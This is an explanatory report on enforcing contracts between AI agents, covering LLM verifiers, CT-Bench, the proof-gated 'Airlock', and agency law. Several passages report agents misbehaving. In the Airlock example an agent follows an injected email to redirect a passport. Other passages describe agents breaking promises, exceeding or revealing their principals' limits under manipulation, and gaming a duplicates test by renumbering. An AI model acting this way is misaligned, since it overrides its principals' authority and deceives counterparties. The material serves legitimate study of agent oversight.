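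These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. When an AI model rechecked a selected set of verdicts on price and other terms, it agreed with only 62 per cent. Most of the disagreements were over terms that the rules had failed even though the page stated them. In the four detailed tests, the AI assistant that rated the websites had also helped write the rating rules. Two of the study's authors also designed RAILS, which is meant to fill the gap that the study describes. A fairly simple remedy would be for the merchant to sign its offer before the agent pays, or for an independent service to record the page.

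### Language models as judges

Language models can interpret an unclear term in seconds for very little money, so they are obvious candidates for work that needs judgement. How well they judge depends heavily on the evidence they get. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan gave nine models invented reports of completed work. When a report was the only evidence, the models approved between 0 and 96.7 per cent of the defective work.

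Four models approved none of the defective work, but they also approved at most half of the honest work, so they were being cautious rather than detecting defects. In matched pairs of reports that differed only in whether the work was defective, no model approved the honest report more often than the defective one. When the evidence included an attested log that listed the failing tests, every model rejected all the defective work. That is an easy test, but it suggests that parties should worry about the evidence before the choice of model.

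Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, studied disputes from Polymarket, where people bet on public events. To settle a bet, someone proposes a result and posts a bond. If another person challenges the result in time, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on it. Otherwise, it stands. One dispute, over whether the Ukrainian president had worn a suit, arose in a market with more than 200 million dollars in trading. The researchers had five language models decide each of 259 disputes three times and took each model's majority answer.

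| Model | Agreed with the final result | Gave the same answer all three times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

The last row shows that a model can be consistent but often wrong. The agreement rates are an imperfect measure of accuracy, since the vote can be wrong. The researchers told the models to search only for information from before each decision, but a model could have come across the result anyway. The researchers also didn't compare the models with a simple rule, such as always upholding the first proposal, and all five models are now old.

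Even if the best figure were a true measure of accuracy, wrongly rejecting one honest dataset in ten would cost the seller about a third of its profit.

A party to a dispute will also try to influence the judge. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested 14 models that marked answers to mathematics problems. Persuasive language accompanying a wrong solution swayed all 14, and they often gave it too high a mark. Warnings in the prompt only partly solved the problem. Judgments about whether a dataset is "clean" are probably open to the same influence.

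One defence is to show the judge the file and the contract but not the seller's description of its work. But Suttle and Lillis (2026) point out in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* that a fair hearing requires a judge to consider both sides' arguments. A good judge is persuaded by the quality of an argument, not merely by the skill of the advocate. The parties could keep their messages from any verifier that checks facts and allow argument only about what the contract means.

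Suttle and Lillis also offer a way to test a model before appointing it as a judge. They took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the human judges had disagreed. They had stronger and weaker models write arguments for each side, then measured how far the verdict depended on which model had written them. They also changed the order of the arguments. Two agents could run a similar test on invented disputes about datasets and reject any model that usually ruled for the side with the better writer. This matters most when one principal can afford a much more capable agent than the other.

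None of these experiments covers a complete dispute over a contract between two agents. Sajja and Zimmermann list arbitration as future work for ContractSim.

### Who appoints and pays the verifier

The parties should choose the verifier when they sign the contract, as with the "Choice of Model" clause that Arbel and Hoffman propose. If the verifier is a language model, it should differ from the models that run the two agents, because language models tend to favour their own output.

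Giving one model too many jobs may also be unwise. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) uses the example of a company that hires a provider to move its computer systems. If a single model reads the bids, chooses the provider, judges the work and sets the payment, a bid that exaggerates the provider's skills might influence the final verdict as well as the hiring decision. The paper proposes recording the provider's claims and forecasts in a fixed form and keeping the choice of provider separate from the judgement of its work.

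A flat fee, split equally between buyer and seller, removes the verifier's most obvious reason to favour one side. But if the seller makes a thousand deals a year and the buyer only one, a verifier that wants repeat business still has a reason to please the seller. A marketplace could assign verifiers at random, although it may itself depend on large sellers for income. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan describe RAILS as neutral, but leave open who would register verifiers and who would hear complaints about their records.

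A seller that does none of the work saves 700 dollars, so it can offer a verifier several hundred to approve an empty file. One dishonest verdict is hard to distinguish from an honest mistake, so RAILS rotates verifiers and audits some of their past decisions. In de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan's simulation, auditing 2 per cent of decisions exposed collusion after a median of about 547 rounds, and auditing 40 per cent exposed it after about 46. If each round were a dishonest deal the size of the dataset sale, the seller would save about 383,000 dollars before detection at the lower audit rate and about 32,000 at the higher rate. Audits are therefore a weak deterrent unless the penalty also covers earlier deals.

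### Appeals and very small purchases

An appeal can correct a mistake only if the money can still be recovered. In RAILS, a party can appeal with new evidence while the payment is provisional, and the verifiers then have to decide again. If they can't decide with enough confidence, a human arbiter can join them.

In the dataset deal, suppose the buyer rejects the repaired file on Monday at 17:00. Even if the verifier ruled at once, a 24-hour appeal period would use up all the time before the escrow expires on Tuesday. The escrow has to last long enough for the ruling, the appeal period and the decision on any appeal.

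Appeals also cost money. Hiring a human arbitrator for 400 dollars may be worth it when the whole 1,000-dollar price is in dispute, but not for a 200-dollar defect unless the loser pays the fee. Polymarket's approach is cheaper when most claims are honest, because nobody votes on unchallenged results. It works only if somebody has enough at stake to check the result and post a bond.

For very small purchases, even an automatic check may cost too much. TessPay applies its full proof to purchases between $10 and $1,000. Below $10 it may use a simple receipt instead, which leaves some risk of disputes, and above $1,000 it requires additional evidence and a longer wait. RAILS similarly uses one automatic check, immediate payment and no deposit for the least risky deals, and reserves human arbiters for the most serious.

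Another option is to check a few purchases at random. Suppose a seller charges 5 dollars to look up a customer record, the work costs it 3.50 dollars and a check costs 2 dollars. Checking every lookup would cost more than the seller's profit, but checking one in 50 costs an average of only 4 cents per lookup. If the checks are always right, losing a 175-dollar deposit for each proven breach cancels the seller's expected gain from cheating. The same deposit can cover many lookups, but the marketplace has to limit how many sales the seller can complete before the first checks are done. Otherwise, a seller could fake a thousand lookups in a minute and save 3,500 dollars, far more than the deposit.

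### What arbitrators would need to know

The American Arbitration Association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce*, published in April 2026, summarises a proposal by the association's president, Bridget McCormack, and David Fischer, the chief executive of Integra Ledger. They want people to be able to establish four things about an agent's actions: who is ultimately behind an action, on whose behalf they are acting, what the parties agreed, and what authority the agent had and where it ended. They argue that no single technical or legal mechanism can establish all four.

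The summary doesn't set out a procedure for hearing disputes, with rules on evidence, fees or time limits. Its four questions would help an arbitrator decide whether a principal had accepted a contract, but not whether the seller performed it. The two sides in the dataset deal could answer all four and still disagree about the quality of the file. The summary also cites no decided dispute between AI agents, so it doesn't show how arbitrators would treat an agent's logs.

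A legal commentary on Mondaq discusses evidence using the example of a consumer whose agent buys running shoes the consumer would never have chosen. Agent payment systems already produce many records of instructions, authority and activity, but it is difficult to prove that the records are genuine, preserve them, connect them to the right transaction and produce them on request. The commentary advises companies to check whether their contracts give them access to the logs they would need in a dispute.

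The dataset contract could require both sides to keep the file, the test results and the relevant logs until the last date for a claim or appeal, and to give the verifier copies on request. Without this clause, the seller's operator might shut down its agent on Saturday and delete the only record of which values the agent had guessed.

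## Contracts that software enforces as the agents act

Deposits, damages and refunds can compensate the buyer after a breach, but they leave the seller's agent free to break the contract. That works tolerably well when a dataset never arrives, but badly if the agent sends the buyer's 50,000 customer records to a stranger, because payment can't undo the disclosure and the loss may exceed everything the seller owns. The parties can instead run the deal through software that automatically makes some breaches unprofitable or prevents them altogether.

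### Contracts that move rewards automatically

The milder form of automatic enforcement lets agents act freely but changes the rewards for their actions. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, studied this with simple agents that learn by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. One agent proposes a rule that transfers reward between the agents depending on what they do. If every agent accepts, the rule binds them for the rest of the game.

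Their first example is the prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each loses 1. If both defect, each loses 2. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. Whatever the other does, each player does better by defecting. A contract can change this by requiring anyone who defects to pay the other player 1.5. A lone defector then loses 1.5, more than the 1 it would lose by cooperating. A player facing a defector also does better by cooperating, losing 1.5 instead of 2. Both players want to sign, because each expects to lose 1 with the contract and 2 without it.

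The dataset deal works the same way if the buyer pays first and a program moves more than 700 dollars from the seller to the buyer when the file does not arrive.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove a general version. With the right contracts available, selfish agents always end up with the behaviour that gives the highest total reward, provided that no agent can gain by changing its strategy at any point in the game. The proof has three steps:

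1. The other agents will reject any contract that leaves them worse off than having none. The proposer can therefore gain at most the highest possible total minus what the others would get without a contract.
2. The proposer can reach that maximum. It proposes the behaviour with the highest total, a fine for any departure as large as anything an agent could earn in the whole game, and signing payments that collect the others' gains.
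3. If the others refused because they gained nothing, the proposer could win them over with a tiny extra payment. A smaller one would always be better still, so it would have no best offer, and refusal cannot be part of a stable outcome.

The theorem requires three demanding conditions: everyone must see the full state of the game, the contract must be able to attach a payment to any action in any situation, and only one agent may make proposals. When agents take turns to propose, the total can fall short, because an agent may steer the game into a position that gives it more bargaining power in the next negotiation. The proposer also takes the entire gain. If the seller's agent were the only proposer, it could demand another 400 dollars at signing, which would leave the buyer with nothing and the seller with 700.

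No agent can break a contract in this model, because the fine reduces its reward whether or not it agrees to pay. In terms of the earlier deposit calculation, the chance of catching a breach is 1, the chance of a false accusation is 0, and the loss can be as large as necessary. The theorem therefore shows what enforcement could achieve if every breach were detected.

The researchers also trained groups of two, four and eight agents in several games. In one game, Cleanup, agents earn a point for each apple they eat, but apples grow only while somebody cleans a nearby river, and cleaning earns no points. The contract in this game set a single number, a payment of up to 0.2 points for each piece of waste removed. Agents with contracts earned far more in total than agents that trained selfishly without them, and more than agents that could only give each other points voluntarily.

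With four or eight agents in Cleanup, however, standard training methods often failed to find good contracts. The researchers had to teach the agents first how to act under randomly chosen contracts, and then which ones to propose. They also designed the form of each contract by hand, whereas two language models negotiating a sale have to work out for themselves which payments to attach to which events.

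### A trading game with promises

Wyse and colleagues gave that harder job to language models in CT-Bench, a two-player game on a board of 16 tiles. Both players start in the top left corner and try to reach the bottom right. The start and goal tiles are green, and half of the others are red and half are blue. Each step uses up one chip of the tile's colour. The red player starts with 14 red chips and the blue player with 14 blue ones, and each has two green chips for the goal. A player scores 20 points for reaching the goal plus 5 for each chip it has left, or nothing if it doesn't get there.

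In the main version, players promise to pay for some of each other's future steps because they can't swap chips directly. Either player can refuse when payment is due. As in the dataset deal, one player often has to perform before it receives anything.

On 20 of the benchmark's 80 boards, both players can reach the goal without help. On another 20, each needs exactly two chips from the other, and on the remaining 40, only the blue player needs help. Six models played against copies of themselves: GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen 3 models. Their prompts told them to be selfish and showed each player the best route for both sides, so the game tested bargaining more than route-finding.

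Without a contract, the players broke 32 per cent of their promises. Haiku 4.5 broke 1 per cent and the smaller Qwen model broke 94 per cent. These figures include promises that players couldn't keep because they had run out of chips, so they don't measure dishonesty alone.

The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract for up to eight turns before the game began. They tried three kinds:

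- **Programmatic trading contract.** The players agree which tiles each will pay for. A judge model, Qwen-3-235B, turns the agreement into structured data, and both players confirm it. When a player steps onto a listed tile, the program moves the chip automatically. A player that has no chip to give immediately scores zero for the game.
- **Natural-language trading contract.** The players negotiate the same thing, but the agreement stays as the text of their conversation. At each move, the judge reads the conversation and decides whether the agreement covers that step. If it does, the program moves the chip.
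- **Points contract.** Each player promises a share of its points if it reaches the goal, and the program transfers them at the end.

### Why the natural-language contracts did worse

The boards where each side needs the other show the largest difference between the two trading contracts.

| Boards where each player needs the other | No contract | Programmatic | Natural-language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
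| Both players reached the goal | 61% | 79% | 46% |
| Steps the contract paid for, per game | – | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Extra promises proposed, per game | – | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Extra promises accepted, per game | – | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Refusals to trade that cited the contract | – | 74% | 94% |

Surprisingly, an enforced contract did worse than none. Wrongful approvals by the judge don't seem to be the cause, since Wyse and colleagues found only three mistakes among 1,155 moves that it approved. That check can't reveal steps the judge wrongly refused to cover, but the two kinds of contract paid for about the same number of steps, so wrongful refusals probably explain little of the gap.

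The two players together needed four chips from each other, but the average contract supplied only 2.6. They had to make further promises to get the rest, and players with a natural-language contract made about half as many. In their written reasoning, these players often cited the existing contract as the reason for turning down a trade. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the models relied too heavily on the natural-language agreement and stopped looking for the trades they still needed.

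That explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed two things at once. Players with a programmatic contract also saw a list of the covered tiles and had to approve it. A missing tile is easy to spot in a list but can go unnoticed in a long conversation. In one published negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, the opening offer would have used a red chip for a blue tile, and the players spent several messages correcting such errors. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing the players a written summary and still having the judge interpret it. If the list made the difference, two agents could keep their contract in prose and confirm a checklist before signing.

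In another version of the game, players could swap chips on the spot. They earned 93 per cent of the highest possible total on the same 20 boards without a contract, compared with 64 per cent under the natural-language contract. Agents need enforcement much less when they can exchange both sides of a deal at once, but they can't do that when one of them must first spend days cleaning a dataset.

### Who gained from automatic enforcement

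On the boards where only the blue player needed help, the programmatic trading contract raised that player's average score by 68 per cent. The red player, which could have finished alone, did not gain significantly. A loyal agent in the stronger position should have asked for compensation for its help, but the models often agreed to an equal number of tiles each. Both players scored more than they could have alone on only 6 per cent of these boards with the contract, and on none without it.

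Bargaining over points gave the stronger player more scope to get favourable terms. In 39 per cent of the points contracts on these boards, only one player was due to receive anything from the other. When the stronger player made a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it finished an average of 7.4 points ahead. Enforcement held the agents to whatever they had agreed, including lopsided terms.

The programmatic trading contract protected only the steps it listed and did not make the players more honest about anything else. With the contract, they made 38 per cent fewer promises outside it, but still broke 29 per cent of those they made.

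The clearest evidence for agents with different principals comes from a smaller test in which GPT-4.1 played against other models on the boards where each side needs the other. The table gives the average scores for each pair, starting with the player that moves first.

| First player / second player | No contract | Programmatic trading contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3-30B / GPT-4.1 | 51.5 / 3.2 | 65.2 / 48.5 |
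| GPT-4.1 / Qwen-3-30B | 0.0 / 8.0 | 54.0 / 47.2 |
| GPT-4.1 / Haiku 4.5 | 69.5 / 60.5 | 60.0 / 60.0 |
| Haiku 4.5 / GPT-4.1 | 63.0 / 70.5 | 60.8 / 59.0 |

When Qwen-3-30B went first without a contract, it kept 6 promises and broke 96, while GPT-4.1 kept 34 and broke 9. Qwen used its partner's chips to finish and then stopped cooperating. The contract helped both models, especially GPT-4.1. Haiku 4.5 kept every promise it made to GPT-4.1, and in that pairing the contract lowered the combined score by 8 to 10 per cent. Each figure comes from only 20 games, so the drop may partly be chance. It would make sense, though, for a rigid agreement to lower the score when the other side would have kept its promises anyway. But an agent usually doesn't know in advance which kind of partner it has.

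These results come from models that are now old, some of them small for their time. The researchers played each board once per contract type, except with GPT-4.1, which played each board five times. Across those repeats, its rate of joint success varied by about 10 percentage points under natural-language contracts and by no more than about 3 under programmatic ones. The difference between 79 and 46 per cent is therefore much more reliable than the exact figures. CT-Bench also makes enforcement unusually easy, because the program holds all the chips and can always track the players' positions, whereas a program can't complete a task such as cleaning a customer file by moving an entry from one account to another.

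### An agent that must prove each action is allowed

Ciliberto and colleagues propose a system that blocks an agent's action unless the agent first proves that the action complies with the contract. They apply it to the contract for the family's three-night trip and visa, which sets a 2,000-euro budget, a 300-euro fee, and limits on hotels and on the use of the passport.

The agency's agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which can run on anyone's computer. Before signing, both sides use hardware attestation to verify which software the computer is running. The Airlock takes custody of the passport and the fee. The agent can act only through five tools, for rating a hotel, booking a room, downloading mail, sending the passport and claiming the fee.

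Whenever the agent wants to use a tool, it attaches a proof written in Lean, a language for mathematical arguments that a computer can check. The Airlock itself writes the statement that the agent has to prove, so the agent can't substitute an easier one. The core of that statement is:

∀*s*′: *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) ⇒ *C*(*s*′)

Here *s* is the current state of the deal and *i* is what the agent asks the tool to do. *D* is a model of the tool, covering every state *s*′ that could arise while it runs, including delays and errors. *C* stands for the contract's constraints. The formula means that the constraints still hold whatever happens during the action. If the agent can't see part of the current state, it has to prove this for every possibility it can't rule out. The proof must also allow for changes that could happen while the agent prepares it.

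Suppose the agent has committed 900 euros to the first night and wants to spend up to 1,150 on the other two. The total could reach 2,050, so no valid proof exists and the booking doesn't go through. If the agent limits spending on the other two nights to 1,050, the total can't exceed 1,950 and the proof is simple arithmetic. The agent can divide the money among the nights as it likes, whereas an ordinary list of permissions might require the family to set a separate limit for each night.

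In the example, the agency's agent tries several things that the family wouldn't want:

1. It tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so the Airlock refuses.
2. It asks for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same recorded 5, because the contract allows only one verdict on the same evidence.
3. It reads an email, supposedly from a visa office, that tells it to send the passport to a new address. The Airlock refuses because the address isn't the consulate's.
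4. It claims the fee while the visa is still pending, and the Airlock refuses again.

The Airlock blocks each action because the proof fails, so it doesn't need to detect that the commission is a conflict of interest or that the email is an attack. Once the agent has booked three nights in suitable hotels and the consulate has granted the visa, the agent can prove that it has reached the goal. The Airlock then releases the 300 euros without asking the family, so the family can't withhold the last payment as some customers did in ContractSim. If the consulate refuses the visa or the 30 days run out, the Airlock ends the contract and returns the money.

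### What the guarantee covers

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, the constraints hold at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes. The Airlock pays the fee only if the agent has reached the goal, ends the contract early only for an agreed reason, and starts one of these two procedures by the deadline. These guarantees hold for any agent, including a malicious one, because the proof covers actions and does not depend on the agent's motives. This is an advantage over reputation or training, because the guarantees stay the same even if the agency's developer replaces the model.

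But the guarantee doesn't make the agent do any work. If the agent sits idle for 30 days, it breaks no constraint, and the family gets its 300 euros back but no trip. Software can block a forbidden action, but it can't force a seller to clean a dataset, so a buyer still needs damages or a deposit if it wants compensation for its lost gain.

The assumptions matter as much as the proof. None of them requires the agent to be honest, but each could fail in practice.

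| Assumption | How it could fail in the travel contract |
| --- | --- |
| The proof checker is sound | A bug lets the agent "prove" that 2,050 is below 2,000 |
| The tool models cover everything that can happen | The payment service adds a fee that the model left out |
| The host runs the agreed software unaltered | Somebody changes the passport's recipient after the proof check |
| The agent is isolated | The agent reads the Airlock's files and sends the passport through its own connection |
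| The records match the world | The hotel cancels a room that the record still shows as held |
| The constraints express what the parties want | The hotel is in one city and the visa is for another country |

The contract treats the rating from the fixed expert, an AI model, as the truth, so a hotel can get a 7 it doesn't deserve by tailoring its description to the model. The proof checker accepts inaccurate ratings as well as accurate ones, so the parties need to check the expert separately. They can test it on difficult and misleading examples before they sign.

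Isolation is also harder when the agent's model runs on another company's servers, because that company receives everything the agent reads. The travel contract hides the passport's contents from the agent, which only needs to send the document. But the dataset seller's agent has to read the customer notes to clean them, so the parties would need to run the model on a protected machine or accept its provider as a permitted recipient of the notes.

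Ciliberto and colleagues have published the theory in Lean, so a computer has checked their central arguments. They leave open whether agents can find the proofs quickly enough and how much work it would take to write the contracts. Reusable modules for common jobs such as payments should help, since much of the reasoning about a payment tool is the same in every deal. Ciliberto and colleagues sensibly want any evaluation to count unfinished tasks as well as violations, because a system could avoid violations by rejecting every action.

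The design also covers only one acting agent under one contract. Subcontracts, and several agents that share resources, would need further work.

### What smart contracts can reach

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that moves digital assets according to fixed rules. Several of the escrow systems described earlier are smart contracts. Smart contracts can make a payment very hard to withhold, but they control only what the blockchain records. For example, a smart contract that has locked the buyer's 1,000 dollars can't stop the seller's agent from emailing the customer records, because the email never passes through the blockchain.

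An Airlock controls a wider set of actions, including bookings and messages, and can make the payments through a blockchain. The table compares an Airlock that controls both the buyer's customer records and its 1,000 dollars with a smart contract that holds only the money.

| What goes wrong | Smart contract | Airlock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The buyer refuses to pay for a file that passed its tests | Prevents it | Prevents it |
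| The seller never delivers | Returns the price | Returns the price |
| The seller's agent sends the records to a stranger | Can't prevent it | Prevents it if isolation holds |
| The seller guesses the missing values | Can't prevent it | Prevents payment only if the goal requires evidence of each lookup |

The third row is the strongest argument for prevention. The buyer can't check afterwards whether the seller kept a copy of the buyer's data, but isolating the agent prevents it from keeping one.

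This wider reach requires the parties to trust more. A smart contract that only moves money between accounts needs little outside information, but one that makes payment depend on delivery needs an "oracle", a service that reports outside facts to the blockchain. The Airlock also relies on outside information whenever it records a hotel confirmation. Technical checks can establish which service sent a message, as Ciliberto and colleagues note, but the parties still have to decide what the message means. For example, "booked" might mean that the hotel once confirmed a room or that the room is still available.

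### Enforcing the wrong agreement

A system that reliably carries out a contract also carries out any mistakes in it. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match, so an agent could satisfy every clause and still book a useless trip. In the dataset deal, an agent that passes the duplicates test by renumbering the copies can prove that it passed, and the Airlock will pay it.

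A person who controls a payment might notice that the other side has exploited a loophole and refuse to pay. Automatic settlement deliberately removes this discretion, because a buyer could also use it to avoid paying for good work. Stronger enforcement makes a loophole more valuable to the side that finds it, and a capable agent can search for loopholes very quickly.

Rigid rules can also block a change that everyone would welcome. If a hotel cancels at the last minute and the only suitable replacement brings the total to 2,020 euros, the family would surely pay the extra 20, but the agent can't book the room unless the contract lets the family raise the limit. Under a harsher rule in CT-Bench, a player without the promised chip scores zero, even if it simply planned badly. Wyse and colleagues acknowledge that precise contracts may do worse in volatile settings where the parties can't foresee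 every outcome.

The parties can catch some of these mistakes before signing. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest an AI "formalizer" that turns the parties' wishes into precise clauses, then searches for outcomes that satisfy the clauses but look wrong. It might show the family a trip with a hotel in Rome and a flight to Madrid, and ask whether that is acceptable. People often find it easier to recognise a bad result than to write a rule against it. But like any drafter, the formalizer can miss bad outcomes, and neither side will see the ones it misses.

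Another remedy is to leave some discretion in the contract. The dataset contract could hold the 1,000 dollars for 72 hours after the tests pass and let the verifier hear a complaint about renumbered duplicates. This brings back the cost of disputes and the risk of false complaints, so it makes sense mainly where the tests are likely to miss something important.

Some agreements are bad for everyone outside them. Two sellers' agents could use an Airlock to bind themselves to a minimum price, so that neither could undercut the other. Cartels often fail because their members cheat, so reliable enforcement would remove one of the public's protections against them. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that some contracts might need approval or disclosure before an Airlock accepts them.

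### When prevention is worth its cost

The case for prevention depends on how large and how reversible the harm is. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the seller's agent will leak the customer records, and a leak would cost the buyer 60,000 dollars. The expected loss is 600 dollars, more than the 400 dollars the buyer hopes to gain. A deposit of 667 dollars reduces that expected loss by less than 7 dollars. If an Airlock cuts the chance of a leak to 0.1 per cent, the expected loss falls to 60 dollars, and the deal is worth making if the buyer's share of the Airlock's cost is below 340 dollars.

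If a file arrives a day late, however, and the delay costs the buyer 50 dollars, a 50-dollar deduction makes up for the loss, and nobody needs a mathematical proof. The dataset contract could therefore strictly prevent copying of the records, hold the price in automatic escrow, and rely on ordinary compensation for late or defective work.

Even the strict part needs to be backed by compensation, because an assumption may be false. A payment service might exceed its promised charge, or the company that hosts the Airlock might fail to isolate the agent. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend that the parties list each remaining assumption before signing and record who accepts responsibility for it, on what evidence, and what happens if it fails. A refund from reserved money can cover a small overcharge that shows up in the service's statements. If 50,000 customer records leaked, the buyer would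 have to claim against whichever company had promised that the isolation would hold.

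## Who is legally bound, and where a claim can be brought

When an Airlock fails or an escrow holds too little money, the buyer has to claim against a human or a company, because an AI agent is generally not a legal person. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, quotes Aaron Rieke, a former official of the US Federal Trade Commission, as saying that lawyers will pursue the company rather than the model.

In the dataset deal, the buyer could consider three companies.

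| Possible defendant | Basis for the claim | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The seller's principal | The contract | It may deny that the agent had authority, or have no money |
| The provider of the agent or its model | Negligence or a defective product | It has no contract with the buyer, and American courts often reject such claims when the only loss is financial |
| The marketplace where the agents met | Its own rules or guarantee | Its terms may exclude liability |

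The claim against the seller's principal is usually the strongest, but the buyer has to show that the agent's acts count as the principal's.

### When two programs can make a contract

American law allowed computer programs to form contracts before language models existed. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has enacted, lets two "electronic agents" form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing or read the terms. The definition of an electronic agent covers programs that act without human review, so AI agents fit it easily. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, which applies only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

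The seller therefore can't escape the dataset contract just because no employee read it. But section 14 leaves the contract's terms to ordinary law and doesn't cover what happens when an agent misreads its instructions. Another section lets a person undo a mistake made while dealing with a program, such as ordering 100 items instead of 10, if the program gave no chance to correct it. That rule protects individuals, so it doesn't help a company whose program made the mistake.

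Under the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in 2024, the parties may agree on who an automated system's actions are attributed to. If they don't, the actions are attributed to the person who uses the system to take them. However, the other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

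A model law has no force until a country enacts it. Two agents can still copy its rules into their contract, and the rules would then apply between their principals wherever the law lets parties choose such terms.

### Two programs and an absurd price

The leading case on mistakes between programs is *Quoine v B2C2*, from Singapore. B2C2 traded on a cryptocurrency exchange that Quoine operated. In April 2017, an oversight by Quoine cut the exchange's software off from outside prices, and ordinary offers disappeared. B2C2's program then used a price its programmer had set for such gaps, 10 bitcoin for one ether, when the market rate was about 0.04. Meanwhile, the exchange's software was automatically buying ether at the best available price for customers who had borrowed it. B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2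 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades rested on a mistake that B2C2 must have known about. But nobody at B2C2 was watching when the programs traded. In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled against Quoine on this point by four to one. The majority reasoned that the programs were deterministic, meaning they did only what their programmers had told them to, so the court should examine what the programmer knew. He had not set the fallback price to exploit other people's mistakes. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought of the trades, and believed that any such trader would have seen an obvious error.

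The majority's approach is hard to apply to a language model because the model's developer knows nothing about a particular sale, and the principal may have given only a general instruction. The model's reasoning may include a statement that a price looks like a mistake. Courts that treat the model like an employee will usually attribute that knowledge to its principal, while courts that treat it as a tool will find that it has no knowledge to attribute.

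In disputes over who is responsible for a program, companies have argued for whichever view suited them. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic Commerce* compares Quoine, which wanted a program's knowledge to count against its user, with Air Canada. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, and the airline described the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal disagreed and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website.

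Suppose the seller's agent offers the dataset for 10 dollars instead of 1,000, and the buyer's agent accepts at once. If the contract stands, the buyer gains 1,390 dollars and the seller loses 690.

| Law | When the seller could cancel |
| --- | --- |
| Singapore | If the buyer's side knew of the mistake, or should have known and behaved unconscionably |
| United States | If the mistake was serious and the buyer had reason to know of it, or if enforcement would be unconscionable, unless the seller carried the risk |
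| UNCITRAL model law | If the seller could not reasonably have expected the offer, and the buyer knew or should have known that |

The American and UNCITRAL rules suit AI agents better, because a court can ask what the buyer should have noticed without deciding whose mind to examine. An American court might still decide that a seller bore the risk by using an agent it had barely tested. The agents can avoid much of this dispute with a clause that suspends any deal priced far outside an agreed range until a person confirms it.

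### When the agent agrees to more than it may

An agent can bind its principal to a bad deal by getting the price wrong. It may also understand the price but lack permission to accept it, as when a buyer tells its agent to pay no more than 1,100 dollars and the agent signs at 1,300.

Ordinary agency law starts with actual authority, which is what the principal allowed. The agent had no actual authority to agree to 1,300 dollars. But the buyer may still owe the money if the agent had apparent authority, meaning that something the buyer said or did gave the seller good reason to believe the agent could sign. The agent's own assurance is not enough. A private limit doesn't protect the buyer if the buyer's website invites suppliers to negotiate freely with the agent.

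The buyer can also ratify the deal by approving it, or by keeping the file once it knows the facts. The file is worth 1,400 dollars, so the buyer would probably ratify at a price of 1,300 but would refuse at 1,500. American law limits this one-sided choice by letting the seller withdraw before the buyer ratifies, and by requiring the buyer to accept the whole deal or none of it.

If a human agent signs a contract without any authority, the other side can usually claim damages from that agent personally. An AI agent has no money to pay damages, so a seller that did 700 dollars of work for a buyer that was never bound may be unable to recover its loss from the agent.

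If the agent is instead treated as a tool, an order it sends is the company's own order. The company is bound even if the order exceeds its internal spending limit, unless the rules on mistake excuse it. *The Next AI Frontier*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, noted in October 2025 that courts had not yet applied agency principles to autonomous AI systems. Until courts choose between the two views, the seller should ask for proof of authority before it starts work.

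That proof weakens the buyer's bargaining position, because if the buyer publishes a limit of 1,100 dollars, the seller's agent will ask for 1,100. The buyer could publish a higher limit, but a court could then hold the buyer to any price up to that figure. It is safer for the buyer's system to keep the limit secret and sign only the final contract, after checking that the price is within the limit.

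### How often agents exceed or outlive their mandate

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests whether agents stay within their authority in SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a set of 1,764 simulated negotiations over matters such as refunds, medical bills and used goods. Each principal gives its agent two limits. The agent may accept an offer that meets the first limit without asking, must ask before accepting one that falls between the two, and must never accept one worse than the second, final limit. The agent also needs the principal's approval before sharing some documents. In 30 per cent of the situations, the principal tightens the final limit at the third turn.

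The other side follows a fixed program, so every model faces the same opponent. It uses seven tactics, including false deadlines and messages with hidden instructions for the agent. Liu ran 17 open-weight models on 1,435 of the negotiations.

| Model | Right outcome with no breach | Acted without required approval | Agreed beyond the final limit | Revealed the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
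| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 75% | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 40% | 2% | 1% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38% | 13% | 3% | 18% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 25% | 23% | 6% | 32% |

Across all 17 models, agents made a deal or shared a document without the required approval in 2 to 23 per cent of negotiations, averaging about 12 per cent. They exceeded the final limit in 1 to 26 per cent. After the principal tightened the limit, 13 per cent of agreements satisfied only the old limit.

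Under agency law, a principal that reduces its agent's authority may still be bound by agreements the agent makes afterwards, if the counterparty had good reason to rely on the old authority and hadn't heard about the change. A principal should therefore notify the counterparty as well as the agent.

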